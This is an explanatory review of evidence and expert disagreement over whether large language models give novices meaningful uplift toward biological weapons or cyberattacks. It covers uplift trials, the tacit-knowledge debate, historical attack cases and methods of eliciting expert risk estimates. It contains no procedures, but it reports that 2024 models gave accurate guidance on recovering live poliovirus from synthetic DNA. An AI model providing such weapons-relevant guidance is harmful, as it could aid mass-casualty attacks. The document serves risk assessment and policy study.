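# How experts and the public assess whether AI lowers barriers to hazardous capabilities

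## What it means for AI to lower a barrier, and who is asked

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer technical questions in fields where expertise takes years to acquire. Some of these fields are dual-use, meaning that knowledge used in medicine or network defence can also be used to cause harm. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have debated whether LLMs enable people without training to obtain biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Most of the research is about biology, and cyberattacks are the second most studied topic.

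People who have studied the question closely still disagree. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in one forecasting exercise, superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) mostly gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists in biological risk did. In June 2025, two policy organisations convened more than 50 experts in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk. Some stressed that chatbots lower barriers for a wider range of people, and others that specialised design tools extend what skilled people can attempt. Several doubted that anyone could yet say how quickly either effect would appear in the real world.

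### Three questions in one

A barrier is anything that keeps a person from causing a given harm, such as a lack of knowledge, skill, materials, money, organisation or motive. AI can weaken one barrier without affecting the others, so the question of whether AI lowers barriers contains at least three narrower ones: whether AI gives a novice useful information, whether the novice can then complete the work, and whether more people will cause harm as a result.

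Someone who has never baked asks a chatbot how to make a three-tier wedding cake. It gives a sound recipe, scaled to the number of guests, and describes the rods that stop the upper tiers from sinking into the lower ones. The information is useful, but the novice cannot learn from written advice how good buttercream feels under the spatula. The sponge comes out uneven, the buttercream splits, and the cake falls over. The following year, the town's weddings have no more home-made cakes than before, because few couples ever wanted to bake their own. Two people may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether chatbots "make wedding cakes easy", because the phrase could mean that the advice is useful, that novices succeed with it, or that more people bake their own cakes.

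Other combinations are possible. A kitchen robot might help the novice finish the cake without making anyone more eager to bake. A rumour that chatbots have made baking easy might lead more people to try it, even if the rumour were false. Similarly, in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, Batalis suggests that the mere perception that a chatbot lowers barriers could attract people who had assumed that biological weapons were beyond them.

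The evidence on whether AI lowers the information barrier has changed. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early experiments and concluded that the LLMs of the time gave a would-be attacker no meaningful advantage over the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested newer models on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), working for up to 13 hours on the longest set. The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and on three of them novices with LLMs did better than experts without them. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and it covers only work done at a computer.

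*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for what people manage to do at the bench, as distinct from gains in knowledge. There is disagreement about how much of that ability is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from colleagues and that written instructions do not convey. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that 5.2% of the participants with LLMs completed all three core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet only, a difference well within chance. The trial's own abstract, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, adds that the LLM group probably got further through the intermediate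 steps. Active Site supplied the laboratory materials, so the trial measured the barrier of skill but not the barrier of access. Like the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trial used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so neither can establish what later models make possible.

Whether more people will cause harm depends on what they want as well as what they can do. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if LLMs gave hundreds of millions of people the skills of the few hundred virologists who come from the top programmes. This holds only if access to an LLM amounts to having the skill and enough of the newly skilled people want a pandemic. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* starts from the rarity of past attacks. It argues that AI's help with planning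 also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet do much to change which method a person who wants to cause harm would choose. Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, asks who would want to do this, and why, even if all the tools were available.

A risk model can treat ability and intent separately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly probability that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, causes an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. The number of people able to do the work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. The probability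 rises less partly because Righetti assumed that graduates, even with AI, would attempt an attack at about a fifth of the rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology. These inputs are largely judgement, and the 90% range around the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

Forecasters also separate skill from harm when researchers ask about both. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Assuming that fivefold gain in skill, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

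### Uplift, and whose uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools, usually the internet. Suppose that 2 in every 100 novices finish a task with the internet alone, and 6 in every 100 finish it when they also have AI. The uplift is 4 percentage points as a difference (6% − 2%), or threefold as a ratio (6% ÷ 2%). Both figures are correct, but "threefold" sounds like a dramatic change even though 94 in every 100 novices still fail with AI.

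Either measure can stay the same while the other changes greatly. If success rises from 40% to 44%, the difference is again 4 points, but the ratio is only 1.1. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio is again 3, but only two more people in every thousand succeed. Converting either measure into a number of extra successes also requires knowing how many people try. At 4 points of uplift, 50 attempts yield two extra successes and 5,000 attempts yield 200.

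Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the larger danger lies with the many people who have few resources or the few who have many. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI. States and well-funded groups may gain little in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a modest improvement may have a larger effect for them because they have the staff and equipment to use it. Lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting. The paper recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting the results by type of user.

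Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. Peppin and colleagues point out that an early classroom exercise, in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, had no comparison group that used only the internet. The exercise could show that chatbots supplied relevant information, but not that they supplied more than a search engine would have. Later trials added such a group.

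Institutions use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, compares several usages. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has tied uplift studies to what bad actors could do in the real world. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the term mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without defining a method. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, a comparison that need not involve people. "Significant uplift" in two documents may therefore not refer to the same measurement.

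The meaning of "novice" varies nearly as much. Here it means a person without training or practice in the field concerned. Zhang and colleagues' 57 participants all had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Of these, 47 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python, while ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. All were novices in biology, but the two groups were different sorts of beginner, and a result for one may not apply to the other.

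### Whose judgments the studies compare

Bench scientists physically handle biological materials in wet labs. They know how often experiments fail, what a failure looks like, and where their students have gone wrong. Their work doesn't teach them what a terrorist group wants or how the police find one. A virologist who last tried a chatbot two years ago may also have a poor idea of what a current one can do.

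Biosecurity analysts study past attacks and weapons programmes, the people behind them, and the laws and safeguards against misuse. Some have worked in laboratories for years, while others never have. In practice, expertise in biosecurity and wet-lab biology often overlaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts, of whom 59% claimed expertise in both fields, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in wet-lab biology only. They came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. The "experts" behind a headline figure can therefore be quite different mixtures of people.

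In cyber studies, the corresponding specialists are security professionals, who know how intrusions succeed and what defenders notice. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can stand in for expert panels, draws on human panels of this kind. Those panels estimated an attacker's chance of success separately from the number of attackers and how many attempts each would make. Righetti separated ability from intent in the same way for biology.

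AI researchers are best placed to know what models can do, how fast they are improving, and what a high test score doesn't measure, but few of them have cultured cells. A briefing paper in the Federation of American Scientists' report identifies the small pool of people who can keep up with both AI and biology as a problem. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) encountered the same shortage across several fields of risk.

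That shortage is one reason researchers turn to superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute invited its superforecasters because of their results in geopolitical tournaments. Superforecasters are practised at turning scattered evidence into probabilities and revising them when news arrives, but they usually have no training in virology or network security and must rely on what others have written. Their track records also come mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and there is little chance to check anyone's calibration on a catastrophe that may never have happened before. The workshop participants left open whether superforecasters can usefully judge, for instance, how much a given AI capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

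Most members of the public have neither technical knowledge nor practice in forecasting, but they know which dangers worry them, whom they trust to manage those dangers, and what they would give up to be safer. A poll can record all of this accurately and still be a poor way to estimate the probability of an attack.

### Why they might disagree

Seven explanations of the disagreement recur in the literature, and several could hold at once.

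- People who have done the practical work may know of difficulties that others overlook.
- Experts may misjudge what novices can do, because someone who has had a skill for decades easily forgets what it was like to lack it.
- Some people reason from base rates, meaning how often such attacks have happened, and others from mechanisms, meaning how an attack could come about.
- The organisers of a panel may recruit people who already hold a particular view of the danger, for example by inviting those who attend workshops about it.
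- Answers may shift with the way a question is put, including the event it defines, the period it covers and the form in which it asks for a probability.
- Trust in institutions, dread of certain kinds of death, and values may shape what people count as a serious risk.
- Careers, funding and commercial interests may give some of those who answer a reason to see the risk as large, or as small.

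## Historical cases and interviews: how hard specialists think the work is

Long before anyone tested whether chatbots could help, specialists were arguing about how much skill it takes to make a biological weapon. Much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, which is central to *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University. She and a colleague had interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. She concluded that governments were guarding materials and equipment, although expertise was harder to obtain.

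### What the documents left out at Stepnogorsk

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says analysts overestimate how easy biological weapons are to make partly because they reason about them as they would about nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, so analysts reasonably ask who can get those materials. Biological materials and equipment have ordinary uses in medicine and industry and are much easier to buy, so analysts who ask the same question about biology conclude that almost anyone could make a weapon.

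Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main counterexample is an anthrax weapon that Soviet scientists designed at an institute in Russia. They sent 400 pages of documents and a sample to the plant that was to produce it, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there tried for two years and failed. The designers then joined them, but production still took three more years. According to her recent article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, they spent the extra years adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions. The resulting weapon was different from the one designed in Russia.

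She uses the case to distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge. Personal knowledge belongs to one individual and comes from years of practice. That person may be unaware of having it, and others learn it mainly by working alongside them for a long time. Communal knowledge arises within a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, because no member holds all of it. Organisational knowledge lies in an institution's habits, including how it divides the work and how people pass on what they learn. In a bakery, the feel for buttercream would be personal, the timing between bakers and decorators would be communal, and the custom of letting apprentices watch every order from start to finish would be organisational.

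In her account, secret programmes are bad at building all of these because secrecy keeps apart people who need to talk to each other. Secrecy also leads leaders to appoint people they trust over experts; in South Africa's programme, for example, a dentist at one point ran one of the facilities.

Stepnogorsk is good evidence that instructions alone may not be enough, since the people who failed worked for a state weapons programme and had full documents and a sample. It is weaker evidence about how long a missing skill delays people, because three of the five years came after the designers had arrived with their tacit knowledge. The plant supplied a superpower's arsenal, so it also had problems of scale and military specification that a small group might not face. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can reply that adapting a process to a new place is itself a tacit skill, but the more broadly she defines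 the term, the less it identifies any one barrier that AI might lower.

Her other timings have a similar weakness, because they are recollections, given long afterwards, of how long it took to meet a military's requirements. Virologists at Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, needed about five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

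One exchange in the interviews shows how much an answer can depend on how the question is asked. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, the interviewer asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course it was easy. She then asked him to go through the work step by step, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know or someone else they would have to recruit. By the end he thought it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. She treats the later answer as the considered one, and it may well be. But anyone who goes through a plan step by step will think of ways it could fail, and her questions prompted the scientists to look for difficulties more than for ways around them.

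### Forty years of predicted de-skilling

De-skilling happens when a technology takes over work that once needed trained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that commentators have predicted it for each new technology since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis, the gene-editing method CRISPR and now AI. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews with biosecurity experts from around late 2023, similarly recalls hearing for 20 years that the latest technology would make everyone capable of bioterrorism.

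Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, examined the prediction as people made it about synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. They had spent years at scientific and security meetings, and they added a review of policy documents and a workshop with 23 participants. They identified five "myths":

- synthetic biology removes the need for skill;
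- amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools;
- cheap DNA makes dangerous organisms easy to create;
- someone could use the field to design radically new ones;
- terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill on a large scale.

By "myth" they meant an assumption that people repeat without checking, which may still contain some truth.

Their evidence against the first myth came from watching beginners. Teams in iGEM, an international competition in which undergraduates engineer simple organisms, had guidance from senior scientists, but students with biological training still did most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up within weeks because the project was too short to teach the basics. Members of an amateur group in Manchester said they needed weeks to learn to handle a pipette properly. A workshop participant compared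 the field to aviation, where standard parts have made aircraft easier to build but have not enabled the general public to build and fly an airliner.

In 2008 a commission set up by the US government judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. According to Second Thoughts, the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

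A run of false alarms is a reason to discount the next warning, but it doesn't establish by how much. Attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out, so their rarity doesn't prove that earlier technologies did not lower the skill barrier. The observations of student teams are more than ten years old. A novice can also describe a failed experiment to a chatbot and ask what went wrong, which isn't possible with a DNA synthesiser. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new tools bring new problems, and that an untrained person can't tell whether the fault lies in the tool or in their own work. Another expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours expected knowledge barriers to fall faster than they had once thought, and worried most about AI telling people which questions to ask, since most would-be attackers don't know this.

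### Aum Shinrikyo and the short list of attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin between 1990 and 1995. Although it had a well-equipped laboratory and a large scientific library, these attempts made nobody ill. Jefferson and colleagues conclude that the cult never took the first real step towards an effective biological weapon.

Specialists agree that the cult failed but disagree about how much expertise its staff had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in her Hear This Idea interview that the staff had no expertise in biology, apart perhaps from a leader whose background didn't fit the work. Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, wrote her 2026 series after interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she describes a cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and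 microbiologists. She says these experts failed because none of them had practised the particular steps involved.

If Aum's staff were novices, a group with better scientists might succeed where Aum failed, and so perhaps might novices with a capable AI system. If they were trained microbiologists, general scientific training was not enough, and advice that brings a novice up to that level might not be enough either. One reader of Olvera's essay, who has worked with DNA, objected that she overstates the skill required and that Aum was so incompetent that another group might not fail as it did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer similarly asked her whether the next group might simply have a better manager. She replied that secrecy would push any leader to put loyalty before competence.

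Aum did succeed with a chemical weapon, a nerve agent that killed more than a dozen people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Its work on biological weapons failed, although the organisation had the same money and the same need for secrecy. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) discusses a study of the cult by Danzig and others, which suggests that biological weapons need more tacit knowledge, while chemists may be able to work from documents. Marris and colleagues question so sharp a distinction. They point out that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that all scientific research involved it.

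Besides Aum, Jefferson and colleagues count two confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. In 1984, a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars to keep voters away from a local election. The anthrax letters of 2001 sickened at least 22 people and killed five, and American investigators attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a Department of Defense biologist. The one fatal attack therefore apparently came from a specialist, but it fits the view that skill is the barrier and the view that access is the barrier equally well, because Ivins had both.

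Three attempts are too few to show how much skill changes the odds of success, and the attempts historians know about are not a fair sample. Aum's failures are known in detail because police arrested its members and prosecutors put them on trial. A group that gave up after a month would probably leave no trace, which makes the work look easier than it is. A plot that the authorities quietly stopped close to success might also be missing from the literature, which would make the work look harder. State programmes left more evidence, but governments kept much of it secret, and the veterans who agreed to talk may differ from those who did not.

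### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the assumption that weapons development requires tacit knowledge has given people a false sense of security. Their main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed 77 people in 2011, eight of them with a bomb in Oslo. Breivik had no formal scientific training and no teacher. He built the bomb using information he found online and kept notes on his work.

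*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, summarizes Brent and McKelvey's paper. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that is useful to a technical project and hard to articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone states it. They break it down into separate capabilities. Breivik, for example, recorded in his notes how he obtained what he needed, chose between alternatives when his sources did not fit his circumstances, and worked out why something had failed. From examples like these, Brent and McKelvey draw up "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words. They also report dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

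Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument in her Georgetown article, though she names no opponent. She accepts that colleagues can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work together, but she objects to analysts who treat all tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that better tools could write down. Instructions from an AI system can contain serious errors that a novice cannot spot. Even perfect instructions would not give the novice manual skill or adapt the method to local conditions.

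She told Hear This Idea a story about laser research that illustrates the dispute. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported sapphire quality measurements so high that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The measurement involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The trick fits into one sentence, as Brent and McKelvey would expect, and a chatbot with access to a description of it could repeat it. Yet the British scientists, who were experts and had watched the Russian do it, needed about another year to match his results.

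The sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge, which Jefferson and colleagues use, clarifies where the disagreement lies. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. "Somatic" knowledge is what a body learns by doing, as in riding a bicycle. "Collective" knowledge comes from people with different expertise working together. Brent and McKelvey's argument is strong for the weak kind. For somatic knowledge, words can tell a person what to practise, and Breivik's case shows that some people will practise alone until they succeed. The collective kind is the least settled. Breivik worked alone, but his project may not have needed a team, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that no individual could possess all the knowledge that a biological weapon requires.

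The strength of Breivik's case as evidence depends on whether making explosives resembles working with living things. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey assert that his operations were easily more complex than those involved in working with animal viruses. But complexity may be the wrong measure. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination in a chemical usually stays a trace, whereas a stray bacterium multiplies until it ruins the culture. The Aum study's contrast between chemistry and biology also counts against the analogy. Breivik was also chosen as a case because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people with similar plans and the same internet access gave up.

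His case is also weak evidence of how a chatbot changes the barrier, because he managed without AI. It is better evidence of how high the barrier was to begin with. If a determined amateur could assemble the necessary skill from websites in 2011, then the barrier was already low, and something else, such as lack of motive, has kept biological attacks rare. In that case AI has less left to add.

The poliovirus dialogues test AI advice but do not involve a person who has to follow it. Kathleen Vogel, who studied the first synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, found that success depended on one preparatory step that published accounts made look routine. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a young researcher came from Belgium to the New York laboratory that had done the work and spent about a year learning that step. He could do it in New York but not after he returned home, and the scientists suspected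 that the water was the cause.

His failure supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. She argues that novices cannot judge advice because they lack experience, but she doesn't account for the feedback they get from experiments. Inexperienced people often learn from failure, and trials are needed to measure how quickly they do so with a chatbot's help. The Active Site trial found no clear gain in completed tasks, which fits her view better than Brent and McKelvey's, at least for models of mid-2025.

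The sceptics disagree about how long the barrier will last. When an interviewer suggested a machine that could look at a dish and tell a beginner whether the cells were healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could hold that kind of knowledge. Olvera reports that even her most sceptical interviewees expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise transferable, though she notes that existing automated laboratories need experts to calibrate them for each new job.

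### Two counts of capable people

In the first essay of her series, published by Second Thoughts, Olvera reported two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey, of RAND, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. Each started with a large group and multiplied its size by the share who would pass a series of tests.

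| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | about 100,000 academic staff and doctoral students in the life sciences | 400,000 to 700,000, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Can perform a common laboratory technique | 75% | no separate test |
| Have the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Have the less common knowledge needed | about a third | 10% |
| Could work for months unsupervised and undetected | no separate test | 1% |
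| Published result | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

Multiplying Sharkey's stated shares gives 5,000 to 7,500 people (100,000 × 75% × 20–30% × ⅓). His published range fits the same calculation if the 75% is left out. Montague's figures multiply correctly, with 400,000 × 10% × 10% × 1% giving 40 and a starting figure of 700,000 giving 70. The discrepancy in Sharkey's figures is small compared with the difference between the two estimates, since Montague started with at least four times as many people and ended with about 1/150 as many.

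Nearly all of that gap arises because only Montague tested for the ability to work undetected. Without that test, Montague's total would be 4,000 to 7,000, which overlaps with Sharkey's. Applying it to Sharkey's estimate would reduce his total to between 60 and 100. The two also differ by a factor of roughly two or three on equipment and again on knowledge, but Montague's larger starting group largely offsets these differences.

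Olvera reports that the two experts, Sharkey and Montague, disagreed about how difficult one late step is and about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. The second disagreement accounts for far more of the difference between their final figures. They therefore disagree mostly about how closely people in laboratories watch each other, although the final figures alone would suggest that they hold very different views of how hard the biology is.

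None of the percentages comes from a measurement of who could do the work. If 10% of people could work undetected instead of 1%, Montague's total would be 400 to 700. Multiplying the shares also assumes that the tests are independent. People with rare knowledge probably work in laboratories with the right equipment, so more of them would pass both tests than the multiplication implies. A risk model like Righetti's, described above, takes the number of capable people as an input, and its results would depend heavily on which expert supplied that number.

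Based on this breakdown, if a chatbot gave everyone in the starting groups the less common knowledge, Sharkey's total would triple and Montague's would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. The chatbot would not provide equipment or keep colleagues from noticing. Both men also counted only people who already work or study in the life sciences, so their figures don't measure how many outsiders AI might add.

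### Incentives on every side

Olvera's essay for Second Thoughts also offers an explanation of why the public hears a more alarming story than her interviewees told. She says the people who know the work best are in laboratories and government agencies and seldom write about it, while the advocacy and policy organisations that do write about it have incentives to emphasise the worst case. She gives no data for this, and her evidence about what practitioners believe comes from people she chose to interview.

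Older work supports part of the claim. Jefferson and colleagues concluded from their years of attending meetings that people in the security field often exaggerate the threat to attract attention and resources. They cite one estimate that American civilian spending on biodefence after 2001 came to more than $70 billion. Marris and colleagues searched six influential reports on synthetic biology and dual-use research and did not find the term "tacit knowledge" in any of them. They also compared how often two articles by Jonathan Tucker, a weapons expert, had been cited. His 2006 article on the promise and perils of synthetic biology, which ignored tacit knowledge, had 96 citations, while his 2011 article, which discussed it in depth, had five.

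That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the earlier article had five more years to collect citations. People who write about biosecurity may also leave out tacit knowledge for reasons other than self-interest. Many have never read the sociology of science. Distance from the laboratory could also make people overconfident without any incentive, a pattern that sociologists call the certainty trough.

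Incentives also affect the people who call the work difficult. Jefferson and colleagues admit that researchers in their own field, the social study of science, tend to stress complexity because it justifies the need for their expertise. A scholar whose best-known book is about barriers could have a similar incentive.

Practising scientists have reasons to make the work sound easier or harder than it is. The founders of synthetic biology told funders that they would make biology easy to engineer, and security worries arose because people believed them. But restrictions on dual-use research apply to scientists' own laboratories, which gives them a motive to describe the danger as remote. A study of British scientists by McLeish and Nightingale, which Marris and colleagues cite, suggests that this motive has limits, since the scientists were willing to spend considerable time on biosecurity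 if officials treated them as guardians rather than naive dupes.

AI companies are in a similar position. A company that wants to release a model benefits if tacit knowledge is a high barrier, because the model's advice then matters less. Brent and McKelvey criticise safety assessments for resting on that assumption. A company may also benefit from describing its model as dangerous, because this makes the model sound powerful. Jefferson and colleagues observed this in synthetic biology, where warnings about misuse reinforced the field's promises. It is therefore not possible to predict from commercial interests alone whether a company will overstate or understate the risk.

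Biosecurity experts disagree about AI even when nobody can identify them, which suggests that public incentives are not the main cause of the disagreement. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and treats pandemics as a major risk, asked more than a dozen senior or mid-career people in biosecurity for their views and offered them anonymity. One dismissed the idea that language models widen access to dangerous biology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", while another thought AI might be extremely good at creating biological weapons within a year. These experts had little to gain from their answers, yet their views were about as far apart as those of people who publish under their own names. However, 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, and anonymity does not remove the effects of a career spent in one kind of institution.

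## How risk estimates are elicited and combined

The biosecurity experts who spoke anonymously to 80,000 Hours clearly disagreed, but their words do not show by how much. Researchers cannot average descriptions such as "hyperbolic" and "extremely good", or check them against later events. Those who want to compare judgments therefore ask for probabilities, using a set procedure called an elicitation. These probabilities are still opinions, and every step of the procedure can change them.

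### Defining the event and choosing the panel

An elicitation starts with an event that someone can later check, such as whether the World Health Organization will, before the end of 2030, attribute an outbreak with more than 1,000 deaths to a deliberate release. "AI will make bioterrorism worse" is too vague, because two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether it had come true. The details of the definition affect the estimate. A higher death threshold lowers the probability, and requiring an official attribution excludes any attack that nobody recognises as one. The estimate also depends on the period. A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 20% over 75 years, so a forecaster who says 0.3% for next year and another who says 20% by the end of the century may agree about the risk.

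The organisers then recruit a panel, usually from whoever is willing to give the time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They call the nine a convenience sample, and the other 34 may see the risk differently.

Organisers who want skilled forecasters look for people with good records. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, uses data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describes forecasting skill as fairly stable. But building a record takes many questions that resolve soon. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways of spotting skill when questions will not resolve for years, including comparing a person's forecasts with those of their peers. This comparison works if the peers are roughly right, but it rewards people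 for sharing any mistake the whole group makes.

Specialists seldom have to state probabilities in their ordinary work, so some organisers train them before asking for estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, gave their panel advice on forecasting and short calibration exercises. A person is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. People can learn from an afternoon of exercises that their ranges are too narrow, but testing whether they can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% would take thousands of questions.

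The briefing also matters, because people adjust from whatever figure they see. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred specialists about the future of AI. One early question asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the briefing put the existing share at 2%. The median expert forecast 18%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that a later version of the study behind the 2% figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. It is unknown what the panel would have forecast if the briefing had said 4% or 6%.

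### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and, working alone, gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of where the group agrees and what the outliers argue, with names removed. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are finished. Because everyone starts alone, the first person to speak can't sway the others' initial estimates, and anonymity makes it easier for a junior panellist to contradict a famous one.

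Suppose that most of a panel puts an attacker's chance of success at 5% and one member says 40%. The summary may reveal that she knows of a recent change in attackers' methods, which gives the others reason to move towards her, or that she misread the question. In both cases the second round should be better than the first. But people also move towards a group because disagreeing is uncomfortable, and the final numbers look the same whatever the reason. *Scalable Delphi* reports that a measure of the spread fell by about a quarter between rounds in Murray and colleagues' panel of nine. That fall may reflect what the experts learned from each other or just pressure to agree.

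The method is slow. *Scalable Delphi* estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. An assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

Murray and colleagues used a variant called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It gives up some anonymity to allow live discussion, which took place in an online workshop where superforecasters questioned the experts about their reasons. For each quantity, an expert gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Research on the protocol suggests that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they must give a range for a preset level, such as 90%.

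Each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and then do a second round. This was a heavy workload, and some of the answers seem to reflect fatigue or distraction. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure supplied for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the supplied figure. Another expert gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

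Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges, indicating more uncertainty, when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. That may be overconfidence, though an expert who disagrees with the group could also be right.

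### Cooke's method: weighting experts by test questions

Delphi normally counts every panellist equally. Roger Cooke proposed a "classical model" in a 1991 book that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers mix the test questions, whose answers they know and the experts don't, in with the real ones. For every question, each expert gives a median estimate, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

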